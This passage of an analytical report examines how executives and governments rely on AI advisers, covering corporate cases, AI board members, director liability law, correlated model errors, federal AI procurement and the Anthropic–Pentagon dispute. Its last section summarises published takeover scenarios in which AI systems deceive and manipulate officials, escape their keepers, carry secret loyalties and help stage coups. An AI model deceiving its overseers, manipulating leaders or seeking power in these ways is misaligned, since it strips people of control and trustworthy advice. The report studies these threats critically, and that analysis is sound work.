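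Kim doesn't appear to have been captured either. He wanted to avoid the payment before he asked ChatGPT anything, and there is no sign that its developer, an outsider or the system itself gained from the result. ChatGPT's first answer matched Park's warning. It then contributed a detailed plan for a goal that one of his executives had told him was risky. Human staff carried out the plan, so he could probably have found a person to write one too, though perhaps not as quickly or privately.

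Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the 2 June conversation. We know ChatGPT's first answer only because he complained about it to Park on the messaging service Slack. Without his prompts, nobody can tell whether he asked for the aggressive tactics or ChatGPT suggested them without being asked.

Drawing on the Krafton case, Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's exchanges with a chatbot may lack the confidentiality that protects legal advice, so opponents may be able to obtain them. Slack messages between executives did at least as much damage to Krafton's case as the chatbot did, although Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger put the chatbot at the centre of the defeat in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*.

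### How much do other executives use AI?

The best survey evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, who are economists at universities and central banks. They surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, and a quarter didn't use it at all. Average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or 3% of a 50-hour week.

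Surveys by companies that sell AI tend to suggest much heavier reliance. SAP, whose business software includes AI features, paid for a 2025 survey of 300 American executives at large companies. Of those executives, 44% said AI advice would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. SAP benefits if executives believe their competitors trust AI, and the question was about what they would do, not what they had done.

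Neither survey measures how much AI influences decisions. An executive could spend an hour and a half a week using AI to tidy emails with no effect on strategy, while Kim's conversation on 2 June may have taken only a few minutes.

### Does the advice improve decisions?

One experiment found that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic. For a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with peers and others consulted ChatGPT, before everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the peer group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. The ChatGPT group also became more confident, and its forecasts were worse.

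The finding about optimism is stronger than the finding about accuracy. Everyone in a session forecast the same price, so 300 forecasts provided far fewer than 300 independent tests of accuracy. If Nvidia's shares had jumped, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The experiment also compared ChatGPT with talking to peers, so it doesn't show that executives would do better with no advice. Still, added confidence could be harmful in a company's leaders, since the survey of flattered chief executives linked overconfidence to a reluctance to change a failing strategy.

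In a field experiment in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues gave randomly selected small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser that they could consult through WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

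The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Weak managers may not have the most to gain from a capable adviser, because they may also be the worst at recognising a bad suggestion. The owners ran small firms and used a model that is now several generations old, so the percentages don't transfer to a multinational's board. But a director may also have trouble recognising bad suggestions when she moves to an unfamiliar business.

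Strategic choices are harder to evaluate because a company seldom finds out what would have happened under the plan it rejected. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had language models rank business models and compared the results with experts' rankings. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings closer to the experts'. An executive who asks once and acts on the reply doesn't get that benefit. Combining answers also won't remove errors that the models share, and those errors matter more if competing companies all consult the same few vendors.

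### AI systems in the boardroom

Some companies have announced AI "board members", but these systems' legal powers and actual work often differ from the publicity. The Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures was the first, in May 2014, when it appointed VITAL, an algorithm that assessed life-science companies. VITAL couldn't legally be a director, because Hong Kong law requires a director to be a human being or a company, and a partner in the firm later described its status as that of an observer. Fergana News nevertheless repeats the common claim that VITAL could vote on investments alongside the other board members. By the firm's account, the human directors agreed not to invest without VITAL's support. If they kept to this, VITAL had a veto, which is more power than a single vote.

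Aiden Insight, an AI observer on the board of the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC, has never had a vote. IHC created the position for it, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the appointment in 2024. IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, 2024). *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC* (Reddy, 2024) reports the company's explanation that the system uses IHC's internal data to predict trends and identify risks. In a later press release, IHC claimed that the system also worked with senior executives and carried out "strategic tasks". By the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results, a second version was giving the board strategic recommendations, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*.

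These accounts of Aiden Insight's usefulness come from IHC, which has an interest in looking innovative, and they include no example of a decision that the system changed. Aiden Insight seems to function like an analyst who sits in on board meetings. Its lack of a vote is little protection against undue influence, because it can still shape the agenda.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, and can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. It attended its first meeting in October 2025 (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting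 of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

More formal documents describe SKAI in more modest terms. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft stock-market filing by Kazakhstan's railway company, describes it as an additional board member appointed "on a pilot basis". It doesn't explain which law allows software to be a director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from the fund's report for 2025, lists SKAI as one of eight members, but the four it counts as independent directors are all human.

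The four independent directors could outvote the other three humans on the board, who are the prime minister, an aide to the president and the fund's chief executive. If SKAI sided with those three, the vote would be tied 4–4. The fund hosts SKAI on its own premises, so staff who answer to the management could perhaps alter a member of the board that supervises the management, to the operator's benefit. There is no public evidence that this has happened or that SKAI has ever decided a vote. Critics quoted by Fergana News called its appointment "a publicity stunt", though one expert thought it could be useful if its training data were well structured.

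### Can directors rely on an AI system?

Company directors can't check everything themselves, and the law allows for this. For more than sixty years, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has protected directors who rely on expert advice (Uebler, 2020). Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on "any other person" if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expertise.

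An AI system doesn't fit this list easily, because it isn't an officer or an employee, and "person" in ordinary legal usage means a human being or an organisation. California's equivalent is also limited to specified kinds of people, as the National Law Review points out. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a director can treat an AI system as an expert under section 141(e). The question didn't arise in the Krafton case, because good-faith reliance on an adviser isn't a defence to breach of contract.

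Directors may still get protection indirectly. If a finance chief uses AI to prepare a report, checks it and presents it as her own, the directors are relying on an officer. They might also argue that they relied on the vendor, which is a legal person, or that the output had become a company record. These arguments are weaker if nobody at the company has examined the AI's output.

Directors can lose legal protection if they rely blindly on other people. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court denied protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company based largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who knew little about the terms. Directors who approved a merger after reading only a two-page AI summary could face a similar argument. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors who use AI to monitor their company needn't understand how the AI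 works internally, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

Courts usually defer to directors' business decisions on the assumption that the directors exercised judgement. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that this assumption becomes doubtful if directors can't understand or meaningfully question the system behind a decision. They also warn that the procedures required by the European Union's AI Act could turn oversight into a formality. A board might complete every required check without asking whether the recommendation was good.

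Section 141(e) protects directors from liability without protecting the company from capture. A board might carefully select a reputable AI system that an outsider has secretly trained to favour one supplier. If the courts accepted the system or its vendor as an expert, the directors could be safe from a lawsuit while the company overpaid for years. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), Delaware's supreme court held that directors overseeing a sale must identify and respond to their advisers' conflicts of interest. The company's bank in that case had its own reasons for wanting a deal. A board could ask an AI vendor whether it profits from the products its system recommends, but the vendor couldn't disclose a secret loyalty that it didn't know about.

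## What happens when many officials rely on the same few AI vendors?

If a company's board picks an AI adviser with a hidden slant, the damage falls mostly on that company. But a government buys AI for all its departments at once, usually from a short list of vendors. A mistake or slant in one model can then reach officials throughout the government, including those whose job is to check one another's work.

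### A dollar per agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that any US federal agency can use. In August and September 2025, it agreed to near-zero prices with four AI developers.

| Product | Opening price per agency | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 for a year | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 for a year | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
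| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027, under the original deal |

GSA's 2025 announcements give the opening prices for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's deal matched OpenAI's. The later terms come from GSA's price list, except for Grok's end date, which comes from Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025). Agencies that got used to a $1 chatbot must now pay OpenAI and Anthropic for what they use. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, though many may never use the tools.

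The armed forces publish figures for use as well as access. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a shared platform that at first offered only Gemini. The department had 80,000 AI users that month, and the platform had 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By the start of September the platform also offered ChatGPT and Grok and had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reports. Someone who logged in once may count as a user, so these figures don't show how much anyone relies on the advice.

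Britain has looser arrangements with some of the same companies. It signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July to explore uses of their models in public services. Consult, the tool that sorted responses to the British water review, belongs to a set of government tools called Humphrey. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Humphrey was based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. British and American officials could therefore get the same wrong answer from the same model and each take the other's agreement as confirmation.

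### What is a third opinion worth?

The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff that the three models on GenAI.mil let them get "a first, second and third opinion". The value of the extra opinions depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a minister follows the majority of five advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and exactly three 30.9%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five always err together, perhaps because they read the same flawed report, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

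Shared mistakes distort a minister's confidence even more than her accuracy. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and five advisers, each right 70% of the time, all say yes. If they are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. If they are all repeating a single source, the odds are still 7 to 3. A minister who wrongly assumes they are independent will think the chance of being wrong is about 1 in 70, when it is 3 in 10.

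Most groups of advisers fall between these extremes. Suppose each adviser estimates the cost of a repair, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The average of n such estimates is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + 0.3(n − 1)) independent ones. Five advisers are then as accurate as 2.3 independent ones, ten are as accurate as 2.7, and a hundred are as accurate as 3.3. Hiring another thousand would barely improve the accuracy, because averaging cancels out only the part of each error that the advisers don't share.

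### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

Related models generally matched most closely. Two versions of Meta's Llama gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which is a problem for governments that buy only the best models. The correlation may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest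 questions, which often have one especially tempting wrong answer. An error in a test's answer key would also cause accurate models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right on about 95% of yes-or-no questions.

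Models from different vendors aren't independent enough for their agreement to reassure a minister much. Their disagreement is more useful. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote failed, some model in the minority had the right answer. A vote discards that information, whereas an official who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed would use it, though she would also spend time checking dissenting answers that turned out to be wrong.

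Consulting a second vendor's model is probably a better check on deliberate slant than on unintended error. If an outsider plants a secret loyalty in one company's model, there is no particular reason to expect it in a rival's. The check is weaker if the outsider publishes misleading material that every vendor's model is likely to use.

All of these tests use an answer key, which usually doesn't exist for questions such as whether a foreign government will back down. This makes it much harder to measure how much models share errors in the strategic advice that leaders want most.

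### Human advisers share mistakes too

Ministers' advisers have never been independent of one another. They have often gone to the same few universities, read the same newspapers and moved between the same jobs. Before the Iraq war, an official who read a dozen Defense Intelligence Agency reports based on the informant Curveball had still heard from only one source.

Real officials may also share errors, so it would be fairer to compare AI advisers with them than with an ideal panel of independent experts. Researchers could give the same policy questions to a ministry's officials and to several models, then measure how often the members of each group were wrong on the same questions. Without such a test, nobody can say that AI advisers' errors are more correlated than those of officials.

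An AI system might make a minister's sources of advice more independent of one another. Suppose she has five human advisers whose errors correlate at 0.3, which makes them worth 2.3 independent advisers. If she adds an AI system that is as accurate as each of them but has unrelated errors, and weights its estimate properly, the total rises to 3.3. She would gain about as much by hiring 95 more people like the first five. The real gain would be smaller, because models learn from human writing and so share some human errors. It would mostly vanish if all five advisers had consulted the same AI system before reporting to her. A minister who uses AI herself may be in less danger than one whose whole staff uses the same system without telling her.

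### One change, every adviser

Most shared errors arise by accident during training, but a developer can also change a model's advice on purpose. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 are the best-known example.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media opinions were biased. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

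The New York Times found a subtler change when it put the same political questions to Grok under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though some answers on social issues had moved left. An official who asked one of these questions only once would have had nothing to compare the answer with. This kind of shift is more relevant to capture than the praise for Hitler, which anyone could see was wrong.

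These changes affected the public version of Grok, and a government version can run on separate instructions. Nothing suggests that the July changes influenced an official's decision. GSA still announced its deal with xAI that September.

A government can also push its vendors to change their models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that GSA officials presented the contracts as part of this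 effort against "ideological bias".

A buyer is entitled to refuse a slanted adviser, and the order's preference for disclosure could help officials discount a slant they know about. But under this order, the administration that receives the advice also decides what counts as neutral. A vendor that wants to keep its contract therefore has a reason to train its model away from answers the White House dislikes, even accurate ones. That would politicise intelligence without anyone having to pressure an analyst. It isn't clear whether any vendor has done this.

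### The government and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic showed that each depended on the other. Until about then, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

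The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, implying that Claude endangered national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, implying that Claude was essential to national security.

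Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Department of War and other heavy users six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The military set itself a deadline of 180 days from 5 March, but Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that it was still moving its classified work off Anthropic's products. The court battle may have contributed to the delay.

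To justify the ban, a Pentagon memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in court contradicted this. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or read what officials type. It can only supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A vendor could therefore slant this kind of system only before delivery, whereas it could slant a public chatbot running on its own computers at any time. Tests before approval might well reveal a general slant, but they could easily miss one that affects a single subject.

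Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. But Hegseth had also declared the company a risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

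On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court will probably agree to rehear it. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and GSA's price list includes Claude.

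The Trump-allied America First Policy Institute defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That fairly describes dependence on any single supplier, including one that sets no usage restrictions.

A vendor's dependence on the government creates a different risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and had little to do with Claude's advice. Even so, OpenAI, Google and xAI have seen what can happen to a vendor that displeases the administration, which gives them a reason to avoid selling it a model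 that officials would dislike. The Pentagon could reduce both risks by using several vendors that it could replace quickly, but the ban left it with one fewer vendor.

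## Which published AI takeover scenarios run through advisers?

In several published takeover scenarios, an AI gives such good advice that officials and executives let it make more and more of their decisions, until they can no longer take back control.

These scenarios show how a takeover could happen, but their detail can make them seem more likely than they are. Every step has to happen, so if a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance.

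### An adviser for the whole government

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each result.

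In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to gather power and remove threats so Agent-4 can flourish. Agent-5 first wins over the committee, which already wants to believe all is well. From December 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to it directly. Almost all do so for hours every day, and within months most senior officials trust it as an adviser. Officials who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do.

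Agent-5 steers officials in small ways. It plays down arguments for anything that would harm its interests, and it arranges favours by telling one politician what another would like. A few people notice the slant, but their evidence is circumstantial and others dismiss them. These officials are captured in the full sense, and the AI system itself benefits.

The advice eventually changes decisions about war and peace. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's system makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special zones where AI runs the factories, and the American military gives Agent-5 a larger role even though it is uncomfortable taking humans out of the loop. In 2029 the two systems propose a treaty to replace them both with a jointly designed successor. The public sees a peace deal, but the successor secretly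 serves the systems that designed it. By 2030 the successor has its own robots and factories and no longer needs to persuade anybody, and it kills almost everyone.

Humans make some of the scenario's worst choices themselves. When China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders, whose company would lose its lead by stopping, ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The scenario also depends on AI research speeding up enormously, the misalignment surviving attempts to fix it, and a rival being close enough to make any delay look dangerous.

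Kokotajlo and colleagues don't assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They claim the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That claim is hard to accept, because no lobbyist has ever advised the cabinet, Congress and the generals at the same time. But Agent-5 seems to owe its influence more to its access and usefulness than to eloquence.

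In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right about persuasion, much of the Agent-5 scenario could still happen, because Agent-5's users believe that it serves their interests and can point to good results.

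Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that people could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to analyse what a persuasive AI told them. This would help only if the second system were independent and not much weaker. In the race ending, the systems that monitor Agent-5 are either outdated or on its side.

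### When the trust is deserved

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. By February 2028 the company's chief executive consults one of them, Safer-3, on most decisions, and the president asks it about geopolitics. Safer-3's 400,000 copies prepare reports on questions they predict people will ask.

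Safer-3 offers the president three strategies: hold back and let China pull ahead, race to defeat China, or make a deal. Safer-3 advises him honestly and predicts that more time would reduce the risk of losing control of later systems, but after consulting his human advisers and the committee, he chooses to race.

Even the more hopeful ending includes a captured government. China's leaders rely on DeepCent-2, a misaligned AI that has advised them long enough to prove its worth and has produced a mass of evidence that it is trustworthy. When American diplomats warn them about it, the leaders suspect a trick. At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces connected to their AI, the Chinese delegates consult theirs on laptops, and the two systems steer the talks. DeepCent-2 then betrays China's leaders in a secret bargain with the American system, and the Chinese government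 falls around 2030. Both the AI and a rival state gain from the capture.

A leader inside AI 2027 would struggle to tell which of its two endings she was in, because both contain almost the same passage, in which AI systems in government manage mass unemployment so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Even in the slowdown ending, AI systems write most of the tests for Safer-4, the first superintelligent version. The human researchers know they may find out too late if those tests are wrong.

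Later debate about the scenario has mostly been about its speed. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind it and concluded that research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would delay superhuman coding systems. The scenario's authors moved towards that view during 2025, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved back towards their original timeline. FutureSearch now finds many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

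In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in the scenario it had published. In the story's 2025, AI assistants are still learning simple tasks such as ordering food. Officials don't get access to Agent-5 until the end of 2027, so accurate predictions for 2025 can't show that officials would come to trust an AI as the plot requires. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* includes how much autonomy people will grant AI, and whether the public will trust it, among its critical uncertainties.

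### Manipulation beside hacking and weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the adviser route more briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014). "Social manipulation" is one of six abilities he thought could help an AI take over, along with strategic planning, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. An AI skilled at manipulation could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade states and organisations to adopt a policy.

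In Bostrom's account, an AI most needs to manipulate people while they can still stop it. He also assumes that one system might become far more capable than all others. The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed this, arguing that progress will spread across many organisations. If he is right, a manipulative adviser would face rivals of similar ability, though in *AI 2027* the rival systems make a deal at humanity's expense.

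Advice plays a smaller part in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). A misaligned system called U3 gains control of the computers at OpenEye, the fictional company that built it. It is mainly the company's staff who rely on U3's work, and the key decision is whether to keep trusting it with research. Deception later helps start a war between the United States and China, and biological weapons kill most of humanity. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presented the story as his worst nightmare and said it wasn't a prediction.

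The war is the step that AI advice could least plausibly cause, because governments would have to act on false information without checking it properly. Officials reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship over a false AI-written report, but they caught the error in time. A system that was trying to deceive them might leave fewer mistakes to find.

### When nobody plots

The AI systems in these stories have hidden aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI wanted power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. States would face similar pressure from rivals. Leaders who resisted would eventually be replaced by others willing to hand decisions to AI.

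Politicians would still make decisions in name, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. This is capture only if the systems have aims of their own or somebody has slanted them. Otherwise it is closer to the arrangement Aghion and Tirole described, in which a principal keeps formal authority after real authority has moved elsewhere.

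Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to replace human labour across most of the economy and the government, as well as to advise the people in charge. Governments have usually needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power to correct their governments. The paper compares a future state that gets its income from AI to one that gets its income from oil and can ignore its people.

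Competition pushes leaders to defer to AI more strongly when mistakes do less damage. Suppose one company checks every AI recommendation, so it makes only 20 decisions a month and gets 19 right. A rival accepts every recommendation, makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right. If a good decision earns £1 million and a bad one loses £2 million, the careful company makes £17 million and its rival £70 million. If a bad decision loses £10 million, the careful company makes £9 million and its rival loses £10 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why competition will probably push leaders to defer on frequent, routine decisions sooner than on whether to start a war. The exception would be a war that moved too fast for humans to make the decisions, which would push leaders to defer despite the stakes.

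The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that could serve as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He suggested that people with well-aligned AI could keep their share of influence by copying any strategy that would let others gain power. With such an AI as her adviser, a president could ask whether her country was drifting out of human control, and what to do about it. But knowing the answer might not help her if no country could safely slow down alone. She might instead ask how to win an arms race, and get excellent advice on that. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift even while every AI system does exactly what its user asked.

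### When the leader is the culprit

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a person could use AI to seize power, most likely a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or warn the press. Advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace them.

Some of these systems might be openly loyal to a leader, while others could have a secret loyalty. An AI company's internal systems could pass a secret loyalty on to the systems they helped to build, which ministries and armies might then use without knowing about it. Forethought thinks a company executive is the most likely beneficiary, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be behind the secret loyalty.

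The same AI adviser could help a plotter and mislead everyone else. A president might ask his AI how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those systems would support a coup. He isn't captured if his AI answers honestly and serves his wishes, but his opponents might be if they regularly followed misleading advice from a system secretly loyal to him.

In one of Forethought's stories, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in the 2030s and fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He agrees, and later orders combat robots to surround the White House. The adviser did what he wanted, but it also set his agenda. If it had suggested warning Congress, he might have resigned instead of staging a coup.

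Another scenario depends on what officers believe about one another. Several companies supply the military with AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. A few plotters take control of that adviser and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. To see why this might work, suppose that 1,000 officers oppose the coup, but each will resist only if she expects at least 400 others to. If the adviser convinces them all that hardly anyone will resist, nobody does, and the coup succeeds. A single deception like this could bring down a government, even though it isn't capture.

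The officers' story is weakest where it assumes that they can't check with one another. A few phone calls between bases might reveal how many people opposed the coup, unless the plotters controlled those channels too. Forethought says its scenarios need AI far more capable than existing systems. In April 2025, it judged that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. It expected this to become easier as AI took over AI development, because fewer people would be watching. Better detection methods might keep pace, but Forethought doesn't claim to know whether they would.

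### How much of the work does advice do?

| Scenario | Who receives the advice | Who gains | What the advice changes | What else does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | American and Chinese leaders | The AI systems | The arms build-up and the treaty | Robot factories, biological weapons |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Chinese leaders | DeepCent-2 and the United States | China's trust in its AI and the treaty | Control of China's AI, a coup with drones |
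| Bostrom | The AI's keepers, states | The AI system | Its release and states' policies | Hacking, new technology |
| Clymer | Staff at the AI company | The AI system | Whether to keep trusting it | Hacking, war, biological weapons |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Politicians and executives | No planned beneficiary | Laws and investments | Competition, replacement of human labour |
| Forethought | The plotter, rivals and officers | A human plotter | How to seize power and whether to resist | Military robots, hacking |

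A rough way to test how much each scenario depends on AI advice is to imagine that leaders refused to take any. Clymer's takeover could go ahead with little change, since U3 relies mainly on hacking and weapons. So could most of Forethought's coups, which use military robots. The race ending of *AI 2027* would change much more, because Agent-5 needs permission to build its factories. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, elected leaders would keep more control over the laws, but companies could still replace workers and weaken voters' influence over the state.

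In several of the stories, money influences decisions without bribery. OpenBrain's products make investors rich, and its rising value lets it buy factories and win political support. A minister might allow another robot zone because it brings jobs and tax revenue, even if her AI adviser says nothing about it.

No prominent scenario of 2026 appears to make advice its main route to power. The question in the title of Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January, also matters for advisers. Rival systems might expose one another's slant, as advisers with opposite biases do in Krishna and Morgan's model, or they might bargain with each other, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's system do. An online essay about persuasive AI comes closer to a takeover through advice. In it, a politician's AI turns him against a trusted human adviser,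 but the story ends before any takeover.

The early steps in these scenarios have the most evidence. Some heads of government already consult chatbots, and the American military gives its staff several. The reported pressure on intelligence analysts to work faster with AI is a small example of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But consulting a chatbot is very different from accepting almost everything it recommends, and there is no public evidence that most officers depend on one system for strategic advice.

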